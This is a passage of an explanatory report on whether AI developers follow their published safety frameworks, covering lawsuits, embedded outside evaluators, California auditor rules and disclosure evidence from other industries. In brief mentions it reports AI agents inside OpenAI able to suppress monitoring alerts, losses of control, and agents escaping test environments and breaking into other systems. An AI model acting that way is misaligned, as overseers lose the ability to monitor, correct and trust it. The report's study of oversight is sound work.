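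The dispute over cooperation also bears on OpenAI's newer promise to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", which it made on 16 September when it published its framework for disclosing incidents. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's and the state's accounts could both be partly right, because a company can hold several briefings without handing over its full list of incidents. But OpenAI knew of more than 80 losses of control, and given its promise, it would have trouble explaining why the state had to go to court for the details.

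Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might lead to an order to improve monitoring, and that it might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. Myrow, who covers Silicon Valley lawsuits, adds that the public may see much less if the two sides settle first.

Four days before the state sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. In the introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. A company could lose on that argument even if it had followed its framework exactly.

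The groups use the companies' warnings as evidence. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and they cite a statement in Anthropic's amended prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The state also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers who read these complaints may well advise their clients to write less, which would be bad for anyone trying to learn about the risks.

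### Promises that companies kept

Compliance is probably better than the cases above suggest, because kept promises get less press coverage. Anthropic published the sabotage risk report it had promised and says it met its roadmap goal for testing weapons filters almost three months early. Google did not mention its framework in its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published a separate report on its framework tests for Gemini 3 Pro.

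A company gives up little by publishing a report, so keeping a promise to restrict a product is better evidence that it follows its plans. Companies have also kept some of these promises. Anthropic, for example, applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August and later limited access to its full cyber capabilities after rating the model Critical.

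Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause is harder to classify. Gallagher counts it among the failures, under the heading of changing the rules. But Anthropic announced the change and published the new text, so it dropped the promise without breaking the version of the policy in force at the time. People who had relied on the promise still lost its protection. Gallagher also criticises the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. She describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. A company will seldom break a plan that has no binding safeguards.

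A company can also keep a strict promise by deciding that its conditions have not been met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative might have been a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, and the cases above do not prove him wrong. But to outsiders, such a judgement would not look like a broken promise. If the virology company's staff reviewed the 66 correct answers and decided that six were too vague to count, the score would fall to 60. The limit applies only above 60, so the company could release the model and truthfully report that it had followed its plan.

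## Who can check a developer's account of its own assessments?

An outsider would need to see the original marks to discover that the virology company had re-marked its answers, and almost no outsider has a right to see those marks. Readers can check that a plan exists and that the promised reports appear, but checking anything more takes access that the company usually controls. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has so far come closer to doing it.

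A developer's account of its assessments contains four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- The plan exists. The virology company published its limit of 60 in March, and anyone who saved a copy can confirm this.
- The company ran the planned tests. It put all 100 questions to the model in May, with web search on. Confirming this takes the test logs.
- The tests measure what they should. A score above 60 really does indicate danger. Judging this takes a virologist, and probably further experiments.
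- The decision followed the plan. The company held the model back until outside experts had tried and failed to get past its safeguards. Confirming this takes dated records of who decided what.

Some of a developer's claims about its assessments can be true while others are false. A developer can run every test it promised, exactly as planned, using questions that measure nothing useful. It can also run excellent tests and ignore the results.

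| Checker | What it can check | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public readers | That the plan exists; sometimes that a report is missing or contradicts the plan | Published documents, including old versions |
| Contracted evaluators, such as METR | Whether the tests measure the danger; from inside the company, potentially all four claims | Models without safeguards, raw results, staff, freedom to publish |
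| Government institutes, such as the UK's AISI | Whether the company's results are plausible, by running their own tests | The model, ideally before release |
| Auditors | Whether the company ran the tests and followed the plan | Logs, unredacted reports, decision records, staff |
| Regulators | That the plan exists; the rest if they can demand evidence | Legal power to get documents and testimony |
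| Employees who report concerns | Any of the four, for the work they see | Protection from retaliation and somebody to tell |

Public readers have limited access, but the Midas Project noticed the missing risk tiers just by reading OpenAI's framework and system cards. A government institute doesn't depend on developers for its income, but its own tests cannot show whether a company ran the tests it promised. California's regulators receive summaries that the companies write, and the state had to subpoena OpenAI to get more.

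### Compliance reviews

A compliance review checks whether a company followed its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could commission one voluntarily. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. The virology company could pass a compliance review with a limit of 95.

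The reviewer first has to turn a framework into something to check. The reviewer could break it into a list of controls and check whether testers asked all 100 questions, whether web search was on, whether the score reached the decision-maker, and whether the release waited for the outside experts. Other options are to grade how mature each of the company's processes is or to work from the framework's own wording.

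The reviewer's findings depend mostly on the evidence the company provides. Homewood and colleagues sort this evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes internal reports on how it carries out its policies. Operational evidence, such as staff interviews, shows whether people follow the procedures, and technical evidence comes from the models, code and monitoring systems. A reviewer with only the plan and the organisation chart would never learn about the re-marked answers. An interview with one of the testers might reveal them, and the original test records almost certainly would.

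The paper suggests three levels of ambition for a review. In the "minimalist" version, one of the Big Four accounting firms looks at structural evidence, and the company announces that a review took place without giving the result, which would tell the public almost nothing. In the "comprehensive" version, an accounting firm and specialists look at all four kinds of evidence every 12 months, and the company publishes a summary report and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. In a version between these, the company publishes only the overall result and shares a summary privately with, for example, a government.

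No existing kind of firm is well suited to the whole job. The paper rates the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and organisations like METR high on AI expertise and low on compliance reviews. It therefore favours pairing the two in the more ambitious version of its proposal. METR was one of the authors' employers, so the paper partly reflects an evaluator's view of what evaluators could do.

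Reviews involve fees and take up managers' and lawyers' time. Some of these burdens are the same for a small company as for a large one. Reviewers can also leak secrets. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may keep quiet in interviews because they fear retaliation or want to protect a valuable release. A reviewer that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, especially if it also sells the client consulting or model evaluations.

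The evidence that reviews improve compliance comes from other workplaces, where researchers found that people tend to perform better when they expect an audit. AI developers could plausibly respond similarly, but the paper does not test this.

Vague promises are probably the greatest obstacle to checking a developer's account. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 wording that it "may also solicit external expert input" before a final decision. Anthropic would keep that promise whether or not it consulted anyone. The paper recommends stating the conditions that would require the company to consult an expert, and asking reviewers to list any commitments too vague to check. That list might be the most useful part of the reviewers' report, because readers could see from it how little a verdict of "compliant" covered.

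Anthropic and G42 had both committed to such outside reviews by May 2025. Anthropic still commits to one roughly every year but not to publishing the results, and none appear to be public. The closest published example is Anthropic's October 2024 review of itself. It reported four shortfalls, including a change to its autonomy tests that it didn't add to its policy, as the policy may have required. The review was unusually frank, but outsiders had to trust Anthropic to find its own failures and report all of them.

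Outsiders have published more about whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. METR has reviewed several of its Risk Reports and has not always agreed with the company. Under Anthropic's policy, a full external reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees, and whether the public redactions are justified. Anthropic must commission such a review when a report on a "highly capable" model is heavily redacted, a condition GovAI calls "a very high bar". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require an external review, which may be private.

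### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see a model mostly when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who receives only the model cannot tell whether the company monitors every place where staff use it.

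On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic said embedded evaluators could verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments, but acknowledged that no standards yet existed for their access or reporting.

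Accenture was an awkward first choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose from a damning report than a nonprofit with its own funding.

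METR's arrangement is much stronger. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

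Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. It has the lowest of three tiers of access, at which evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic could therefore block an unfavourable review, so a favourable one would be weaker evidence than if SecureBio were free to publish either way.

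OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with four organisations, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will separately assess OpenAI's monitoring.
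- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its own models.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI analyse training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Most of this work concerns whether OpenAI's tests and monitors detect what they should. For example, Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks examining how well those tests capture deception and manipulation. This is valuable because companies rely on their alignment tests and outsiders can rarely inspect them. But such an examination wouldn't necessarily reveal whether OpenAI had followed its framework when it released a model.

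The terms also fall short of what Altman promised. In NPR's report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

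Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

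Suppose a tester at the virology company told an evaluator working under these terms that colleagues had re-marked six answers. The evaluator would have to find the original marks or persuade the company to confirm the story. If the company refused, the evaluator could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the tester had said. Some such rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken and an unconfirmed accusation could be unfair, but it still gives the company considerable control over the kind of evidence most likely to expose a broken promise.

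Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which is less demanding, and did not mention the pledge. That criticism is fair, but OpenAI could still fulfil the pledge later, and even these assessors will see far more than outsiders saw a year ago.

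Both companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators have called for full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts, and access for several groups at once. With several groups involved, a company would find it harder to drop all its critics unnoticed. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they assess, but a company that controlled access could still exclude an evaluator it disliked.

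### California's rules for auditors

California has begun to regulate auditors of AI companies through two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises both. From January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors registered with the state to offer or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

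AB 1405 bars auditors from taking a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, so an evaluator that had helped the virology company write its questions probably could not audit whether the company used them properly. Auditors also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

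Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but Illinois will from 2028. Wiener's vetoed SB 1047 had a section on third-party audits, which he left out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The registration rule concerns compliance with state law, so it may not cover much of the work now under way, such as a review of Anthropic's voluntary policy or Apollo's study of whether models subvert their developers.

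The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* on 10 November 2026 to guide California in carrying out SB 53. Scott Singer led the writing, with Marta Ziosi and eleven others. They describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. They defend this as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that might soon be out of date. They also want California to build up its evaluators and assessors, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

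The report says that early choices will shape California's approach for years, and how detailed a framework must be is one of them. Detail affects verification because a verifier can check a stated limit or number of questions against the logs, but can do little with "appropriate tests". Even if a framework is detailed, the verification part of "trust but verify" is still weak, because SB 53 gives the state no routine power to inspect those logs.

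People with the right knowledge and no ties to the companies will be hard to find, as the report's list of contributors shows. Since finishing their work on the report, one author has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives the confidential summaries.

On 18 November, a separate group of experts convened by Newsom recommended going much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the group wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The group would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

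If checks were mandatory, companies couldn't choose whether to be checked. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in the Jefferson Public Radio article that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which can make it harder for assessors to get deeper changes made. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent this. Both problems are real, but even a minimal inspection of the logs would have exposed the virology company, which could refuse that inspection under a voluntary system.

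### What employees can report

Employees can sometimes check claims that outsiders can't, because they saw the work firsthand. In its policy, Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version was misleading. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and can report them to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. The board receives quarterly updates on the reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

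According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), SB 53 also lets some employees sue a developer that retaliates against them, although only the attorney general can enforce the rest of the act. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that once an employee has shown a violation on the balance of the evidence, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did. Courts may also award the employee lawyers' fees.

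SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who maintained the virology company's servers might see from the logs that testers had switched off web search, but SB 53 would probably not protect her if she reported it. Other California laws might, since the act adds to existing remedies, but she would need a lawyer to find out. The definition of who qualifies seems too narrow for a law that depends so much on insiders.

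Employees may also hesitate to talk to the evaluators their company has invited in. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with independent safety organisations. The public evidence does not show who is right. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, outside evaluators may learn less from the interviews OpenAI allows.

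## What has required disclosure done in other industries?

Outside checks on AI developers are too new to have produced much evidence. But governments have for decades required other industries to disclose risks, and researchers have measured some of the effects. In the better studies, mines and water utilities broke safety rules between a tenth and a third less often once they had to publicise their violations. A study of restaurant hygiene grades has held up less well, and report cards for heart surgery may have done harm. The closest parallel to a published assessment plan is in medicine, where researchers must name the outcome they will measure before they run a trial.

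### Clinical trials

A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of arteries. If researchers can choose among these measures after the trial, they will often find one that makes the drug look good, just as the virology company could have picked a flattering comparison if it had published nothing in March. Trial registries exist to prevent this. At the start of a trial, researchers enter their primary outcome, the main measure of success, in a public database that records the date.

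*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

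Another finding makes registration a plausible cause. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

But the study has no comparison group, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Registration arrived for all of these trials at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes around 2000. They found that researchers used placebos about as often as before, so tougher comparisons do not explain the fall. They could not rule out that better routine heart care had left less for a new treatment to add, or that the institute's closer involvement in designing trials had made a difference.

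Registration also doesn't ensure that researchers follow their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against each trial's protocol or registry entry from before the trial. It found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of them (87 percent). Researchers had correctly reported 76 percent of their planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were new.

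All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require researchers to declare such changes. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

The 87 percent figure may overstate the problem. The team counted trials with as little as one undeclared change to a secondary outcome, and did not judge whether any change altered a trial's conclusions. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it leaves the main results unaffected. That defence does not cover the 13 trials in which researchers failed to report at least one planned primary outcome.

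The two studies are compatible. Registration seems to constrain researchers most on the primary outcome and much less on everything else. It also let the team find the changes, although checking a single trial took one to seven hours. A published AI safety framework could work the same way if its commitments are specific and somebody has the time to compare them with the results.

Even if registration caused the whole fall in positive findings, it changed what researchers reported about treatments, not how well the treatments worked. A plan could likewise make a developer's reports more honest without making its models safer. Studies of mines, water utilities and restaurants come closer to measuring whether disclosure makes organisations behave more safely.

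### Mines

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform passed in 2010, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include safety records in their financial reports. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that these companies must list violations for each mine, along with pending legal matters and total penalties, including penalties they are contesting.

Mine owners registered with the SEC had to disclose their safety records to investors, although the same records were already public elsewhere. Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared mines that had SEC-registered owners with mines that did not, and found that safety citations and injuries both fell by about 11 percent. They concluded that requiring companies to disclose information to investors can have real effects even when the information is not new. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure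 as Tool for Social Change* describes a version of the study that covered 151 registered owners and put the fall in injuries at 13 percent.

The fall in injuries is particularly useful evidence because a fall in citations alone could have meant that inspectors had become more lenient. Investors also gave managers a reason to care about safety. According to *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the paper, companies lost an average of 0.39 percent of their value when they disclosed that one of their mines had received an imminent danger order.

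The main doubt about the comparison is that mines were not assigned to registered owners at random, so anything else that affected only those owners at the time could look like an effect of disclosure. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that productivity fell, so the mines probably gave up some productivity for the extra safety. AI developers that slow down to test more carefully would make a similar trade.

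### Drinking water

Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to report to their customers each year on water quality, including any violations of federal standards. The largest must mail the report and post it online, medium-sized ones can publish it in a newspaper, and the smallest need only supply it on request.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities that had to mail their reports reduced their violations by 30 to 44 percent. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, cites the same study as finding a 40 to 57 percent reduction in severe health violations.

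That study covered one state, which had too few utilities in each size group to separate the effects of mailing, publishing and posting. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) repeated the analysis with 46,900 systems across the country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* They matched each system above a size cut-off with a similar one below it, by region, ownership, water source and past violations, and compared how their violations changed after 1998. Systems that had to publish a report had about 33 percent fewer health violations, and the reduction lasted until the data ended in 2001.

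The national study supports the general finding from Massachusetts but not the importance of mailing. When Baker and colleagues tested the mailing rule separately, they found no significant effect. In a model that combined all three rules, mailing had a small additional effect and online posting had none.

There are two larger reasons for caution about the 33 percent result. It disappears when the researchers both leave out systems with more than 10,000 customers and fully allow for differences in size, so it may depend heavily on the bigger utilities. The study also counts violations, not illnesses. An earlier study found that some water systems timed or chose their samples to avoid detecting a violation, and the researchers cannot tell from the national data whether this became more common.

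The utilities may have improved because operators learned from preparing the reports and then improved their processes. Baker and colleagues think this more likely than pressure from customers, although they had no data on the processes to test it. Customers could not switch to another supplier, since nearly every utility is a local monopoly. They could have complained, but if public pressure had caused the improvement, one might expect it to vary with customers' income, education or politics, and it did not do so consistently.

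### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a hygiene grade to display in the window. An A meant an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a study published in 2003, reported three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, where restaurants had to display the card.
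- Revenue at A-grade restaurants rose by 5.7 percent, compared with 0.7 percent at B-grade restaurants, and fell by 1 percent at C-grade ones.
- Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

The third result mattered most because fewer people in hospital would have shown that kitchens really were cleaner. Inspection scores alone could not show this, because inspectors might have graded more generously once a low score could drive customers away. Every restaurant in the county received a card at its next inspection, so the researchers had no ungraded group whose scores they could use for comparison.

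*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this result did not hold up with 26 years of hospital data instead of five and added records of reported illnesses. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck Southern California, including Los Angeles, a few years before the cards were introduced. The end of that outbreak accounted for much of the drop that Jin and Leslie attributed to grading.

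Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not introduce grades, but its salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found almost the same "effect" of grading there. When they used Southern California as the comparison group and corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles was close to zero.

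In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that hospital admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none, and salmonella was already declining in both Los Angeles and Orange County by 1996. The fall in admissions is therefore poor evidence that disclosure reduces illness.

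By the time of the correction, nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grading. Officials or commentators had cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those findings may still be right. But higher scores remain hard to interpret. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A grew from 58 percent when the programme began to 83 percent in 2003, but Ho's *Fudging the nudge* found uniform grade inflation in San Diego.

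### Report cards with little effect, or a bad one

Ho and colleagues describe the wider evidence on disclosure as mixed. They cite a 2012 study by Werner and others, which found that nursing home report cards led patients to choose better-rated homes, but that the effect was "minimal". Choosing a nursing home is more urgent and harder to undo than choosing a restaurant, so a published rating may matter less than an available bed or a short drive.

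Report cards on heart surgery may have left patients worse off. Dranove and others concluded in 2003 that the report cards reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital can lower its death rate more easily by turning away the people most likely to die than by operating better, and this hurts the patients who most need help.

Leslie raised a similar worry about the idea of grading health insurers. He told Stanford GSB (2005) that insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the criteria were not the ideal ones for them. An AI developer could similarly train a model to pass the published test without making it safer in other situations, or concentrate on the risks that outsiders grade.

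### What the more effective cases had in common

Disclosure seems most likely to change conduct when everyone is measured the same way, somebody can act on the result, a bad result hurts the discloser, and someone other than the discloser checks the result. The table compares the cases on these conditions.

| Case | Measure | Who could act on it | Cost of a bad result | Who produced or checked it |
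|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Outcome chosen by the researchers in advance | Journals and doctors | A public correction, if the journal prints one | Researchers; outsiders could compare the registry entry |
| Mines | Federal citations, and injuries | Investors | Lower company value | Inspectors, for citations |
| Drinking water | Federal water standards | Mainly the utilities' own operators | Few lost sales | Utilities, which reported to regulators |
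| Restaurants | County inspection score | Diners | Lower revenue | County inspectors |
| AI developers | Tests and thresholds chosen by each company | Regulators, investors and business customers | Possible fines, lawsuits or delayed releases | Mostly the companies |

The clearest difference for AI developers is that SB 53 lets each one choose what to assess and what result is good enough, whereas a restaurant could not choose its own inspection questions or decide that a score of 85 earned an A. Researchers running trials also choose their own outcomes, but registration can still help because it fixes the choice before anyone sees the result. AI developers are less tightly bound because they can publish a change to their framework up to 30 days after making it.

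Whether disclosed information reaches an audience also depends on where it appears. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent alert about the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by another 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get a second. By comparison, a biological risk result deep inside a long system card reaches few people who are choosing a model.

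Even well-informed customers have less reason to act on AI risk than diners have to act on restaurant hygiene. Diners protect themselves by avoiding a dirty kitchen, but a business that chooses a safer model is still exposed to a weapon that somebody else builds with a different one. The business may prefer the model with the more alarming cyber score, because a model that can find software flaws is useful for fixing them.

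Investors may be a better audience, since a large lawsuit or a forced pause would cost them money. The mining study suggests that putting facts in a financial report can matter even if a company has already published them elsewhere. AI companies that sell shares to the public will have to tell investors about material risks, and Anthropic's prospectus already contains statements about its safety thresholds. It is much less certain that investors would punish a company for missing a safety commitment that did not affect its profits.

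The water utilities improved even though their disclosures had little audience and little commercial cost, so they are the exception to the idea that disclosure needs both. If they learned from having to write their reports, AI developers might too. For example, the staff responsible for a test might notice a gap when they have to explain how they chose the threshold. The benefit would probably be greatest at companies that had no regular process before, and smaller at the leading developers, which already tested their models and published frameworks before the law required it.

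AI developers resemble water utilities more than restaurants because they do most of the measuring themselves. This is a reason to worry that they will test strategically, as researchers found in the water industry. The journals' response to the correction letters also showed that finding a discrepancy may achieve little unless somebody can require a correction.

These conditions come from only a few cases, none of which clearly meets all of them. They are a reasonable guide to where disclosure might work, but too weak to predict how any particular company will respond.

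### Where the comparison breaks down

The simplest problem is that there are so few AI developers. Baker and colleagues had tens of thousands of water systems, so they could detect a fall of about 0.04 in annual violations per system, from an average of roughly 0.12. Ten AI developers with the same rates would together commit about 1.2 violations a year without disclosure and 0.8 with it. Researchers would need many years of data to distinguish that difference from chance, and by then the companies and their models would have changed greatly.

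SB 53 also has no obvious comparison group. Researchers could compare mines that had to put their records in financial reports with privately owned mines, which did not. But SB 53 applied to all large frontier developers in the same month, and most of them had already made voluntary commitments. Developers outside California's reach or below the law's revenue threshold differ in too many other ways to be a good substitute.

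Changes in the tests also make it hard to compare results over time. The Los Angeles study had to adjust for a July 1997 revision of the inspection criteria, which raised scores by about 8 points on average, nearly twice the estimated effect of the grade cards. Baker and colleagues ended their study in 2001 partly because several water standards changed soon afterwards. AI developers replace tests much more often, sometimes between one model and the next, because models quickly reach the top score. Results from different tests can't show whether a developer is becoming more careful.

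The hardest problem is that the worst harms from AI may not have happened yet. Researchers could count injured miners and people hospitalized with food poisoning, and so check whether better safety records went with fewer injuries and illnesses. Nobody can yet do this for AI-assisted biological attacks or a catastrophic loss of control. A developer's scores and safeguards could improve for years without anyone being able to tell whether the risk had fallen, and a single disaster would be little evidence of whether disclosure had made others less likely.

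Smaller failures could be a partial substitute. AI agents have already escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems, and researchers could track how often this happens, as they track water violations. Companies would need to define and report such incidents in the same way. Researchers would also have to assume that small failures and catastrophes have the same causes. That seems plausible for agents that evade their controls, but much less so for a person using a model to build a weapon.

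## Does publishing a plan change what an AI developer does?

Publishing a plan probably changes some of what leading developers do, mainly how early they build safeguards and which models get them. But the evidence comes from only a few cases, and in each the company had other reasons to act. There is less evidence that a published plan can make a company stop developing a model. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, and OpenAI's stops in 2026 mostly followed incidents in which its models got past their controls.

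Even if a company keeps a promise, the promise may not have changed what it did. Suppose the virology company sees its model score 66, delays the release and brings in outside experts, as it promised in March. Its head of safety or its lawyers might have insisted on the delay anyway. To measure the plan's effect, we would have to compare what the company did with what it would have done without a plan, which nobody can observe.

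The company could also have written the same plan and kept it private. Its staff would still have known the limit of 60, and its managers might have respected it. Publishing adds only what outsiders can do with the plan and the consequences for the company of changing or breaking it publicly. In most of the available cases, the effect of having a plan cannot be separated from the effect of publishing it.

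### How a plan could help or backfire

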